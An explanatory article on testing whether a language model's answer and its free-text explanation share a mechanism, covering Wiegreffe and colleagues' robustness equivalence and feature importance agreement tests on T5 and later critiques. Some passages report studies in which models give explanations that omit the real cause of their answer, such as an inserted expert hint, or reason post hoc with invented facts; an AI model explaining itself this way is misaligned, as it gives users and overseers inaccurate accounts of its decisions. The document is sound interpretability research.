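# Robustness equivalence and feature importance agreement: testing whether a model's answer and its explanation share a mechanism

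## Why a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer

Robustness equivalence and feature importance agreement are two tests for language models that answer a question and explain the answer in ordinary prose. Researchers use them to look for signs that the answer and the explanation come from a shared computation inside the model. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) proposed both tests in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*.

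One question used in the study is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". A version of Google's T5 language model, further trained on questions of this sort, correctly picked "have fun" and gave the explanation "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". The explanation is a little odd, since the people are presumably also trying to eat, but it points to the correct choice, and a forgiving reader would accept it.

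The hamburger explanation could be true of people without being true of the model. It would be true of the model if, perhaps, the model compared the three choices, ruled out two as things nobody tries to do, and chose the one that was left. But the word "friends" could instead have led the model to choose "fun" because the two often occur together, and the sentence about "the only thing" could have had some other origin. There is reason to suspect this because the same model used similar wording on other questions, writing that a house is the only place that would have air conditioning and that transfer of information is the only appropriate option with a boss. This doesn't prove the hamburger explanation wrong about the model, but rereading the explanation can't show whether it is right.

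### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers should stop conflating two terms from earlier work on interpretability, plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. To show why the difference matters, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

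Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that explains its answers by marking random content words when it is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who work with it would soon make better decisions, because the more plausible-looking explanations would accompany correct answers, but the marks would have nothing to do with how the system decided.

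They also hold that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model did, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and suggest asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A method might do well enough on film reviews but badly on question answering. Wiegreffe and colleagues offered their two tests as a first attempt to place models that write free-text explanations on that scale.

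Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as something researchers assess only through proxies, each with its own assumptions, because nobody can observe the decision process directly. The verdict depends a good deal on which proxy they choose. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls the explanations of large language models "questionably faithful", partly because a model generates them by the same process as its predictions and without access to information about that process. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more hopeful, but it tests whether an explanation helps a second model predict what the first will do on related inputs. Explanations did help, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the second model's wrong predictions. An explanation can be informative on average and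 still badly mislead about one decision. In a driving dilemma reported in the same paper, a model's choice contradicted its own explanation once the pedestrians' genders were swapped.

### Selected words, free text, and the order of writing

Some explanations consist only of words from the input. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) calls these highlights. A highlight is *sufficient* if the selected words alone lead to the same answer, and *comprehensive* if the remaining words do not. Researchers can test both properties fairly directly by deleting words from the input and checking whether the answer changes.

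The words of a free-text explanation can't be deleted from the input in this way, because they may not occur there. Yet free text is sometimes needed, because the input doesn't always state the reason for the answer. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "the city government denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence". The word "they" refers to the city government because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters, and that reason appears nowhere in the sentence. Similarly, no selection of words from the hamburger question contains the step from eating with friends to having a good time.

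A written explanation can affect the answer only if the model writes it first. The T5 model wrote "have fun" before its explanation, so the explanation cannot have caused the answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. *Explanatory* faithfulness requires that the explanation reflect the decision process. *Causal* faithfulness also requires that the answer depend on the text of the explanation, as it can in chain-of-thought, where a model reasons in words before it answers. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) adopts the same distinction and notes that an explanation written after the answer can still be faithful in the explanatory sense. Even when a model writes its reasoning first, that reasoning does not always produce the answer. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) cites evidence of this from earlier experiments,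 in which features planted in the prompt biased models' reasoning.

If a model answers before it explains, its explanation can at best be an accurate report of how it reached the answer. Whether the model has any tendency to give accurate reports depends partly on its training data.

### The human explanations behind the models

The hamburger question comes from Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E), a dataset that Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Explain Yourself!*. They took an existing set of multiple-choice questions, showed crowd workers each question with its correct answer, and asked why that answer was the most appropriate. For the hamburger question, one worker wrote, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Version 1.0 has three choices per question and 7,610 training examples, while version 1.11 has five choices per question and 9,741 training examples.

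*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) adds human explanations to a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence, the premise, entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In one pair, the premise describes a woman standing behind a laughing child in a swing, and the second sentence describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The correct answer is neutral, and the human explanation is that "child" does not imply daughter and "woman" does not imply mother. The dataset is much larger than CoS-E, with about 549,000 training examples, and its instructions, unlike CoS-E's, asked for explanations that make sense without the sentence pair.

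The explanations in CoS-E vary in quality. Rajani and colleagues removed those that gave no reason beyond the answer being the only correct or obvious option, and had workers write new ones. But the T5 model often generates the phrase "the only thing", which suggests that similar explanations remained in the dataset. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that the wrong explanation "rivers flow trough valleys" appears with 529 different questions in version 1.11, probably because one person wrote it each time. Narang and colleagues found the explanation "health complications" attached to a question about what one fills with ink to print, for which the answer was "printer".

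Even a flawless dataset of this kind would not reward a model for accurately describing how it reached its answer. The workers already had the correct answer and wrote down why a person should accept it, so a model trained to imitate them learns to defend an answer as a person would.

### Joint models and pipelines

A *joint model* is a single model that produces both an answer and an explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues used a method from Narang and colleagues, which puts the word "explain" before the input and trains the model to output the answer, then the marker "explanation:", then the explanation. The method changes only the text used for training.

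A *pipeline* splits the work between two models. The first, which never saw answers in training, reads the question and writes an explanation. The second reads the explanation, but not the question, and picks the answer. For CoS-E, it also sees the list of choices. Because the second model has little besides the explanation to base its answer on, researchers describe pipelines as faithful by construction.

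Even when a pipeline predicts only from words selected by its first stage, those words may not show how it reached its decision. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) explain that the first stage can make the decision itself, then select whatever words will lead the second stage to the same decision. It can also encode the answer, for instance in the positions of the selected words. To test whether this was possible, they had a separate classifier guess the pipeline's decision from the pattern of selected positions alone. On a two-way film review task, it was right between 52% and 63% of the time for three pipeline methods, where chance is 50%. They note that this does not show that the second stage uses the pattern, only that nothing prevents it from doing so. Free-text explanations don't need a code because they can state the answer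 directly, as 58% of the human explanations in CoS-E v1.0 do with the correct answer.

For reasoning tasks, Wiegreffe and colleagues objected to pipelines for the more practical reason that they performed badly. They used T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the pipeline's two models together had twice as many as the joint model. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Its last two columns are for an answering model that reads human-written explanations, first without and then with the original question or sentence pair.

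| Dataset | Joint model | Pipeline | Human explanation only | Human explanation and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E v1.0 | 64.84 | 53.47 | 84.84 | 90.42 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 55.61 | 45.45 | 68.63 | 80.84 |
| E-SNLI | 90.81 | 89.11 | 97.67 | 98.72 |

They trace the pipeline's losses to two causes. One is that the first model must implicitly choose an answer to explain, though it was never trained on answers. When they fed explanations from both systems to the same answering model on CoS-E v1.0, it reached 62.00% with the joint model's explanations and 53.47% with the pipeline's. The other is that an explanation is often not sufficient by itself. In an example from Camburu and colleagues, "A woman is a person" supports entailment for one pair of sentences and contradiction for another. On CoS-E v1.11, the answering model gained 12.21 points when it was given the question along with the human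 explanation.

That last figure probably overstates the point. If the explanation is just "health complications", adding the question is bound to help, even if good explanations would be sufficient on their own. On version 1.0, where Wiegreffe and colleagues did not see the same annotation problems, the gain was 5.58 points. But people struggle with that version too. When Rajani and colleagues showed crowd workers only the human explanation, they picked the right answer about 52% of the time. On E-SNLI, where explanations are self-contained, the gain is about one point, so the case against pipelines is weak there. Camburu and colleagues' best pipeline on that dataset was about two points less accurate than their joint model, but they manually graded 64% of its explanations as correct, against 35% for the joint model, which they had selected for accuracy alone.

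An obvious fix is to let the second model see the question too. Rajani and colleagues did this and raised accuracy on the CoS-E v1.0 validation questions from 63.8% to 72.6%, though on v1.11 the same method scored slightly below a model without explanations. However, this fix removes what made pipelines attractive, because a second model that can read the question can answer without using the explanation.

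### Two outputs from one model

The remaining option, the joint model, is more accurate, but nothing guarantees that its explanation describes how it reached its answer. Narang and colleagues acknowledged that their model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". Wiegreffe and colleagues raised the concern that a large model with spare capacity, trained both to answer and to imitate human explanations, might learn to do both well without relying on shared information in its parameters.

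Such a model could still look coherent. T5 generates its output one token at a time, with each token conditioned on the earlier ones, so the answer "have fun" is already available when it begins the explanation. It would need little more than that to produce a sentence about the answer. Another output suggests that the answer and explanation may be produced separately. Asked what a computer might cause for someone who uses it to talk to their granddaughter, the model answered "stress" instead of the correct "happiness", and explained that "a computer is used to communicate with a granddaughter". This explanation is true and relevant, but it would fit "happiness" equally well.

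To test whether a model's answer and explanation are connected by more than topic, a researcher can change the input and observe how both respond. A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each input token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the token in all further computation. A researcher can shift these numbers slightly, which is not possible with a word. The *gradient* measures how much a tiny change in each number affects the model's score for a given output. An *attribution* condenses the gradient into one score per input token, an estimate of how much that token influenced the output.

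A joint model yields two sets of attributions, one for the answer and one for the explanation. In the hamburger case, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the answer depended heavily on the tokens of the choice "have fun", while the explanation depended more evenly on the whole input, with peaks at words such as "trying". It is hard to judge by eye from a single question whether two sets of attributions are similar, so the two tests take measurements over whole datasets instead. A model shows robustness equivalence if its answers and explanations stay stable or break down under the same amounts of noise in the input embeddings. It shows feature importance agreement if the input tokens important for the answer are also important for the explanation, and vice versa.

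## What matching behaviour can show about a shared mechanism

Robustness equivalence and feature importance agreement both concern how a model's outputs respond to its input, but researchers measure them to learn about the computation in between. The argument that connects the two runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation can be faithful only if the process that produced it has some association with the process that produced the answer.
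2. If the two processes have such an association, the answer and the explanation will respond to the input in similar ways.
3. So if the answer and the explanation respond differently, that counts against the explanation being faithful.

Matching behaviour doesn't prove that a model's answer and explanation share a mechanism. Measles causes a fever, so a patient with a normal temperature probably doesn't have measles, but most patients with a fever have some other illness. Wiegreffe and colleagues call association a necessary property of faithful explanations and write that their measurements do not guarantee faithfulness.

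Premise 1 is not true by definition, because an explanation could be accurate by luck. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, separate the accuracy of a model's claims about itself from their *grounding*, which requires that the claims arise from the process they describe. They had models from the open Qwen3 family choose between products for fictitious characters, and asked in a separate conversation how much each character cared about price, noise and so on. Even without training on the characters' preferences, all but the smallest model described their own choices better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions. If so, a description could be right without deriving from the choice. Premise 1 is safer if it is limited to explanations that are *reliably* accurate, and users need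 that reliability anyway.

### Four things the two outputs could share

The abstract of the 2020 preprint requires the internal mechanisms behind the answer and the explanation to be "meaningfully correlated", whereas the abstract of the version published in 2021 concerns how far the answers and explanations themselves "are associated". The published wording is closer to what the tests measure, but someone relying on an explanation would be more interested in whether the mechanisms are correlated.

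"Mechanism" is also ambiguous. An answer and an explanation could share at least four things, and the tests are more informative about some of these than others.

| What is shared | What it would mean for the hamburger question | Robustness equivalence | Feature importance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Both outputs depend on the word "friends" | Weak evidence, because the noise hits every token | Direct evidence |
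| Parameters | The weights that matter for choosing "have fun" also matter for explaining it | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |
| Representations | One internal state, perhaps for enjoying company, feeds both outputs | Indirect evidence, if noise that corrupts the state damages both | Indirect evidence, if the state depends on particular words |
| Reasoning steps | The model rules out "indigestion", and the explanation draws on that step | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |

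T5's answer and explanation share parameters and representations in a minimal sense, whatever the tests show, because the model has a single set of weights and generates every token of both using the same encoding of the question. The important question is whether the parts of the computation that determine the answer also shape the explanation.

Faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, mostly concerns a model's reasoning steps. But a faithful explanation need not repeat those steps. A model could work out its answer, record internally how it did so, and use a quite different mechanism to put that record into words. The explanation does need a causal connection to the steps, and agreement about which input words matter is far from enough to show one.

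Atkinson and colleagues looked for a connection between choosing and reporting in the model's parameters. Partway through training, their largest model's choices followed the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later in training, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training included no examples of reporting. Starting from these two stages, they trained 32 pairs of small add-on weight sets, each pair on one new character. They then scored how much each part of the added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern and 0 an unrelated one, the average similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that did not.

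All 64 models chose well, so their choices alone would not have distinguished the two groups. The setting is narrow, because the reports were lists of numerical weights rather than sentences and the hidden preferences followed a simple linear formula. The value of 0.34 is also not very high. Accurate reporting went with some overlap between the two computations, but far less than if a single computation produced both the choices and the reports.

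### How much a pass should count

How far a pass or a fail should change someone's mind depends on how often models of each kind pass. The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that half of all models share a mechanism, in whichever of the four senses is at issue, that 95% of the sharing models pass a test, and that 80% of the non-sharing models pass it too. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a model which passed is a sharing model:

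P(sharing | pass) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) ≈ 0.54

Among 1,000 such models, 475 of the 500 with a shared mechanism would pass, as would 400 of the 500 without one. A pass therefore raises the probability of a shared mechanism only from 50% to 54%. The failures would be 25 models with a shared mechanism and 100 without one, so a failure lowers the probability to 20%.

The pass is weak evidence because 80% of models without a shared mechanism also pass. For a pass to raise the probability of a shared mechanism to 90%, that rate could be no higher than about 11%. A second test with the same pass rates wouldn't help much. Passing both would bring the probability to about 58% if the tests made their mistakes independently, and the probability would be lower if the same shortcut let models pass both.

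Nobody knows the real pass rates, and 80% may be too pessimistic. But any model that writes its answer before its explanation can use at least one shortcut.

### The explanation can read the answer

T5's answer is part of its input when it generates the explanation, and that alone could make the two outputs match. For example, a system could have two separate parts, one that picks an answer and another that takes the question and the chosen answer and writes a sentence supporting it. Without noise, the system answers "have fun" and explains that people enjoy eating with friends. When noise flips the answer to "tasty", the second part writes that hamburgers taste good. The answer and the explanation have changed at the same amount of noise, which would count as a match, even though the second part had no access to how the first part chose the answer.

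*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, discusses a version of Rajani and colleagues' system in which a separately trained GPT model explains another model's answers. The explainer's only connection to the other model is the answer it receives. The survey questions whether the explainer used even that, because its explanations were nearly identical without the answer. A separate explainer that did follow the answer could do well on a noise test while sharing no parameters with the answering model.

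This shortcut helps less with feature importance agreement. When a researcher computes attributions for the explanation, the answer already written is fixed text, so its influence on the explanation does not show up as influence from the input. The two sets of attributions could still agree for a related reason. An explanation that follows the answer "have fun" will probably repeat those words, and the model may use the choice "have fun" in the question to do so.

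One way to check for the shortcut in the noise test is to fix the answer:

1. Run the model on a question without noise and record its answer, say "have fun".
2. Add noise to the input embeddings, including amounts at which the model, left to itself, would often give a different answer.
3. Make the output begin with "have fun" and the explanation marker, whatever the model would have answered, and let the model write the explanation.
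4. Repeat this for many questions and noise levels, and compare the point at which these explanations deteriorate with the point at which the free answers did.

If the explanations still support "have fun" at noise levels that would have flipped the answer, the original match probably depended largely on the written answer. If they get worse at about the same noise levels as before, the written answer can't explain the match, though strong noise may simply be disrupting everything the model does. A useful second experiment adds no noise to the question and inserts a wrong answer. A model that justifies "tasty" as readily as "have fun" can at least explain an answer it didn't reach, although it might still use its own decision when it has one.

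Even the fixed-answer control would miss an answer that the model has settled on internally but not written. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that the final answer can be read from a model's internal activations before it begins to reason in words, and that pushing the activations towards another answer can change the model's conclusion. When the researchers pushed models towards wrong answers, the written reasoning sometimes relied on invented facts and sometimes reached a conclusion that didn't follow. The answer and reasoning of such a model share a representation of the conclusion, but not of the grounds that the explanation was supposed to give.

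*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) reports the closest thing to a fixed-answer experiment, varying a known cause of the answer instead of adding noise. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that a domain expert had settled on a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards to explain their answers, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%.

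The explanations might have drawn on the real cause without naming it. As Eftekharizadeh points out, the text would look the same whether or not the explaining computation used the expert's opinion. Eftekharizadeh gave the models a set answer, asked why they had chosen it, and used three methods to look for an influence of the expert sentence inside the model. In three of the models, no method gave a result that passed its control. In the most promising case, changing a model's internal state along a direction that encoded the expert's choice had a clear effect, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled data reproduced 61% to 76% of it. The fourth model passed the control on one measure, but the real and control interventions for that measure differed in size.

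Eftekharizadeh concludes only that a causal link is "not established", since the influence could run through parts of the model that the methods didn't reach. Like the made-up 80% in the Bayesian example, the scrambled comparison estimates how good a result would look if the thing being tested for were absent. Without it, the effect would have looked like evidence of a shared mechanism.

### A shared score can still produce a mismatch

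The problems so far concern inferences from a pass. Premise 2 is also open to question, and if it is false, the inference from a mismatch fails.

Wiegreffe and colleagues distinguish four outcomes under noise: the answer and explanation are both stable, both are unstable, only the answer is stable, or only the explanation is stable. When only one is stable, they conclude that the two "cannot be strongly associated within the model". This conclusion seems too strong because of how models choose answers.

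A model answers with whichever choice scores highest, so small changes in the scores usually don't change the answer. Suppose a model's answer and explanation both depend only on one number, the lead of "have fun" over the next best choice. The model answers "have fun" whenever the lead is above zero. If the lead is large, it explains that having fun is what people do with friends. If the lead is small, it writes "people eat hamburgers with friends", which is true but doesn't single out any of the choices. If noise then reduces the lead from 2.0 (large) to 1.2 (small), the answer stays the same but the explanation stops supporting it. The test records a mismatch even though both outputs depend on the same number.

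These numbers are again invented, and a single case like this would not matter much in a test that averages over a dataset. But if good explanations generally need a larger lead than correct answers do, they will deteriorate at lower noise levels on many questions, and the averages will differ too. The mismatch can also go the other way, because the model also picks each word of the explanation from competing candidates. Eftekharizadeh notes that if a model always writes its most probable next token, an intervention that doesn't change which token is most probable leaves the text unchanged. The measured effect can then be zero even though the intervention changed the model internally.

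Feature importance agreement works better on this example. If the shared number is *s*, the answer's score is *f*(*s*) and the explanation's score is *g*(*s*), then by the chain rule their gradients with respect to the input are *f*′(*s*)∇*s* and *g*′(*s*)∇*s*. These are multiples of the same vector, so the two outputs rank the input tokens by importance in the same order, at least if we ignore the sign of the influence. Thresholds don't interfere, because the gradient responds to changes in the score that are too small to flip either output. Real explanations depend on more than one number, and some input words matter to them only because they help the model write a sentence.

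A noise test could gain this advantage by measuring probabilities instead of counting flips. One of Eftekharizadeh's two measures does this for the explanation, using the model's next-token probabilities. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* similarly proposes that tests that edit the input measure how much the model's uncertainty across the possible answers shifts, rather than whether the answer flips.

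This shows that an association between the two processes makes matching behaviour likely but doesn't guarantee it, which doesn't refute the claim that faithful explanations need such an association. In the Bayesian example, only 5% of sharing models failed, so a fail lowered the probability of sharing from 50% to 20%. If thresholds and similar accidents raised that failure rate to 15%, a fail would lower the probability only to 43%, and we would learn rather little from either a pass or a fail.

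### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that none of the existing tests of free-text explanations measures faithfulness, including the one they propose. They say the tests measure *self-consistency*, which is whether a model's answer and explanation fit together, as judged from its inputs and outputs. Faithfulness concerns the process inside the model, and a model can have either property without the other. A consistent answer and explanation may come from pathways that share no parameters, and a model could use the same parameters for both and still contradict itself.

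They compare such tests to a police officer questioning a suspect. A story that has held up for hours may collapse at the next question, so a verdict of "faithful" is always provisional. They would prefer something closer to a lie detector, which relies on signs the suspect can't easily control.

Parcalabescu and Frank also ran a range of existing tests on the same eleven models and five tasks, and the results varied widely. On e-SNLI, the share of cases in which the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, often scored close to 0% or 100% because it largely ignored the changes that the tests made. Parcalabescu and Frank take these results as support for their position that none of the tests measures faithfulness. The results show that the tests can't all be measuring the same thing, but they are weaker evidence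 for that position. Some tests check whether written reasoning affects the answer, while others check whether an explanation mentions an inserted word, and a model could reasonably do well on one and badly on the other. The comparison did not include robustness equivalence or feature importance agreement.

They suggest that T5 may have done well on those two tests because the standards were too loose for how similar the answer and explanation must be under noise, and for how many input words to treat as important. They suggest its success may also reflect design choices that Wiegreffe and colleagues neither justified well nor varied. If so, the tests would be too easy to pass, which is the same problem as a high pass rate among models whose answers and explanations don't share a mechanism.

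The two sides largely agree on the logic, though. Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and they acknowledge that Wiegreffe and colleagues had already said the same of their own two properties. In their published abstract, Wiegreffe and colleagues claim only that the results indicate T5's "potential" for producing faithful explanations. That wording seems fair, because the evidence might raise someone's confidence only from 50% to 54%.

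Part of the remaining dispute is over the word "faithful". *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses it to mean the extent to which an explanation reflects, and is consistent with, the model's answering behaviour. In one of its tests, an explanation counts as faithful if editing it to support a different answer leads the model to give that answer. By this definition, a consistency test measures faithfulness, at least in part. But changing the definition won't tell a user whether the word "friends" decided the answer, which is a question about the model's process. *From Plausible to Actionable* goes further, arguing that existing methods for evaluating faithfulness are not suitable for explanations that language models give of themselves.

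Parcalabescu and Frank want future work to examine the model's internals, but they admit that nobody has established how different the parameters behind the answer and the explanation can be before the explanation stops being faithful. Atkinson and colleagues could interpret a similarity of 0.34 because they had inaccurate reporters to compare it with, and because they knew from the models' choices which reports were accurate. For a single model explaining a single answer about a hamburger, there is no such comparison, so 0.34 would be hard to interpret.

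## Adding noise to the input: robustness equivalence

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested for robustness equivalence by adding increasing amounts of noise to the questions given to a joint T5 model and recording when its answers and its explanations went wrong. They trained the model on clean text and added noise only at test time.

### How the noise enters

T5 receives each input token as an embedding. If *x* is the embedding of "hamburger", the test replaces it with

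*x* + *ε*, where *ε* ~ N(0, *σ*²)

Here *ε* is a list of random numbers, as long as the embedding, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and variance *σ*². Because the mean is zero, the noise does not push the embedding in any particular direction on average. The variance sets how far the noise moves it. Wiegreffe and colleagues show outputs for variances from 0 to 35 in steps of 5. The typical shift in each number is the square root of the variance, about 2.2 at a variance of 5, 4.5 at 20 and 5.9 at 35. The model always wrote its most probable next token, so only the noise could change its output.

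Noise of this kind moves the embedding of "hamburger" to a point that probably corresponds to no word, not to the embedding of "sandwich". It does the same to every other input token, including the answer choices and the word "explain" at the start.

The test distinguishes four outcomes. Two are matches, in which either both the answer and the explanation are robust to the noise, or neither is. If the model still answered "have fun" but now explained that a hamburger is a hamburger, the outcome would be a mismatch.

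An answer *flips* if it differs from the one the model gave without noise, whether or not the original answer was correct. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured both flips and accuracy, and they describe the curves for accuracy and unflipped answers as almost identical. They must mean the shapes of the curves, because without noise 100% of answers are unflipped by definition, while only 64.84% are correct on CoS-E v1.0.

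### The explanation quality score

Counting changes wouldn't work for explanations, since an explanation can change its wording and be just as good. Wiegreffe and colleagues instead measured whether an explanation helps another model find the correct answer:

explanation quality score = accuracy of a helper given input and explanation − accuracy of a helper given the input alone

Both helpers are also T5-Base models trained to give the correct answer, and one of them was trained with human explanations as part of its input. The noise test adds noise to the joint model's input but gives the helpers the clean question. The second term is therefore constant, and any change in the score comes from the first.

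The score adapts an older idea, *simulatability*, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues had the helpers predict the correct answer instead, because under heavy noise the model's answer is often too garbled to predict. They chose an automatic score because they had more than 250,000 outputs to evaluate. As a check, one of the researchers rated 60 examples from each of two datasets by hand and agreed with the score 82.5% of the time.

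The table gives the values without noise. The third column follows from the second and fourth by addition.

| Dataset | Helper, input alone | Helper, input and joint model's explanation | Score | Joint model's own accuracy | Score for human explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-SNLI | 90.95 | 90.09 | −0.86 | 90.81 | 7.77 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 69.16 | 62.95 | −6.21 | 64.84 | 21.26 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 61.75 | 55.69 | −6.06 | 55.61 | 19.09 |

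The joint model's scores are all negative, so a helper does better without an explanation than with one from the model. These scores may be weak evidence about the quality of the explanations, because the joint model is often wrong, and a clear explanation of a wrong answer will lead a helper to the wrong answer too. On every dataset, the helper's accuracy with the explanations is within two points of the joint model's own accuracy, which is roughly what we would see if the helper adopted whatever answer the explanation supported. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can result from poor explanations or from poor answers. This ambiguity matters much more once noise starts to make the answers worse.

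### What happened to T5

This is how the model's output for the hamburger question changed with the noise:

| Variance | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | have fun | "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do" |
| 10 | have fun | "eating a hamburger with friends is fun" |
| 15 | have fun | Almost the original wording, plus "while eating a hamburger with friends" |
| 20 | Fragments of the question | "a hamburger is a hamburger" |
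| 25 | None | "is the only thing that is", then a row of quotation marks |
| 30 | "a indigestion:", repeated | None |
| 35 | The letter "a" and a row of punctuation | None |

Up to a variance of 15, the answer is correct and the explanation supports it. From 20 onwards, neither is usable.

The averages for CoS-E v1.0 follow a similar pattern. Accuracy falls most steeply between noise variances of 15 and 20, and the explanation quality score is lowest at 20. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that the answers and explanations are both stable up to 15 and unstable from 20, and that the model therefore shows robustness equivalence. On CoS-E v1.11, the score is also lowest at 20, and most of the change in the answers comes between 10 and 20. On E-SNLI, most of the change in the answers comes between 15 and 30, and Wiegreffe and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

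The paper doesn't explain why the model tolerates more noise on E-SNLI. This may be because the model always answers with one of the same three words, which it learned in training, whereas on CoS-E it has to recover the wording of the choices from the noisy input.

The quality score rises again beyond its minimum, even though the explanations don't improve. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the helper stops using explanations once they are bad enough and answers from the question alone. In the hamburger example, the output at 30 still names a wrong choice, "indigestion", which could mislead a helper, but the output at 35 names nothing. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore treat every explanation beyond the minimum as unstable. This is sensible, but the scale is odd. A helper that ignored the explanations entirely would produce a score near zero, which is better than the −6.21 for T5's intact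 explanations, so a row of punctuation can score higher than a fluent sentence.

### How close is close enough?

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared the steepest part of one curve with the lowest point of another by eye, and concluded that the answers and explanations broke down together. They did not say how far apart the two points would have to be for the model to fail the test. Parcalabescu and Frank's complaint about loose standards applies here.

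The comparison is also lenient because a curve reaches its lowest point only at the end of its decline. Suppose explanation quality had started to fall at a variance of 5 and reached its minimum at 20, while accuracy held steady until 15. The explanations would have started deteriorating long before the answers, but the two landmarks would be the same as they were for T5.

The spacing of the noise levels could hide smaller differences. If answers broke down at 16 and explanations at 19, both changes would fall within the same step. This may not matter much, since the typical shift in an embedding grows only from 3.9 to 4.5 between 15 and 20. The step from 0 to 5 produces a much larger shift, half of the total at 20. But in the four examples that Wiegreffe and colleagues print, the outputs at 5 are identical to those without noise, so this step probably hides little.

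In a stricter version of the test, researchers would find two noise levels for each question: the lowest at which the answer flips and the lowest at which the explanation no longer supports the original answer. They would then report how often the two levels are within, say, one step of each other, having decided in advance what share counts as a fail. They could also repeat the test with other kinds of noise to check whether the match depends on adding Gaussian noise to every token at once.

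### Matching curves, unrelated failures

Even with a finer grid and a stated threshold, averages over a dataset would not show whether answers and explanations fail on the same questions.

Suppose we test a model on 400 questions, once with low noise and once with high noise. Under low noise, 95% of its answers and 95% of its explanations are stable. Under high noise, both figures are 5%. Within each noise level, whether an answer is stable is independent of whether its explanation is stable.

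| | Both stable | Only answer stable | Only explanation stable | Both unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise | 361 | 19 | 19 | 1 |
| High noise | 1 | 19 | 19 | 361 |
| Pooled | 362 | 38 | 38 | 362 |

In the pooled results, the answer and explanation match in 724 of 800 cases, or 90.5%. The correlation between the two is also high:

(362/800 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.81

But the correlation within each level is zero. If half of all days are rainy, two strangers who each carry an umbrella on 95% of rainy days and 5% of dry days will match just as often, because they have the same weather.

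A graph of this model would show two identical curves falling from 95% to 5%. A model whose answers and explanations always failed on the same questions would produce the same graph. Wiegreffe and colleagues define their four cases for individual outputs, but they rely on curves that average over a whole dataset (950 questions for CoS-E v1.0). Answers and explanations do break down together in their printed examples, but four questions are too few to settle the matter, and noise with a variance of 25 or more would have ruined almost any output.

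Comparing answers and explanations within a single noise level would be more informative, preferably at a level where about half of the answers have flipped and about half of the explanations have failed. For T5 on CoS-E v1.0, that level would probably be between 15 and 20. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, answer and explanation would both fail or both hold up on about half of the questions, so a match rate of 80% would point to a connection. That connection could still have a fairly uninteresting cause. Long or difficult questions might be more vulnerable to noise, and an explanation generated from a flipped answer will tend to change with it.

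### A quality score that depends on the answers

The explanation curve partly measures the answers, because its score depends on whether a helper gets the question right. This makes the two curves more alike than they would be if they measured separate things.

One of the printed examples asks where a man who wants air conditioning while he watches the game is likely to have it installed. Without noise, T5 correctly answers "house". At a variance of 20 it answers "movie theatre" and explains that "movie theatre is the only option that is not a movie", followed by a string of numbers. The explanation is nonsense, but it clearly supports the answer the model gave. A helper that relies on this explanation will choose the wrong answer, so the quality score falls. If this happened on many questions, accuracy and explanation quality would drop at the same noise level even though every explanation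 still agreed with its answer.

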